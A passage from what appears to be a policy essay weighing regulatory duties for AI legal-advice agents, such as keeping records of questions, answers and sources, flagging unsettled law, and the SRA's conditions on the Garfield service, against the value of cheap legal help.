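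A firm could produce a perfect table for every client while its lawyers approve the advice unread, and the mandate would then make unchecked advice seem more credible. This is a stronger objection to a duty to display the state than to a duty to keep it, because a second lawyer can use a record that the first one ignored. Keeping a record can also burden the client, who may have to fight over privilege if an opponent demands it.

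**Access to cheap advice.** Without cheap services, many people would get no legal help. When the SRA authorised Garfield, the SRA's chief executive said that "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on useful innovations. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to bring a successful claim over a defunct electricity meter. People who give up a good claim on a chatbot's advice rarely appear in the news. A mandate might help them if it exposed bad advice, but it would harm people like the student if it drove cheap services out of the market.

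Limited duties would avoid much of this. The law could require providers of legal advice agents to keep the questions, answers, sources and version dates for a fixed period, and to give them to the client on request. It could also require the advice to name any legal element that the agent has identified as unsettled. Both duties would let providers choose how to design the agent and would reveal few secrets. But the second duty would not cover agency work if the agent never identified it as an issue.

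The SRA's conditions for Garfield suggest another approach, limiting what an agent may do. The ban on proposing case law protects clients even if they never read a record, but it would also stop Garfield from helping someone like Dana, whose claim depends on a court decision about agency time.
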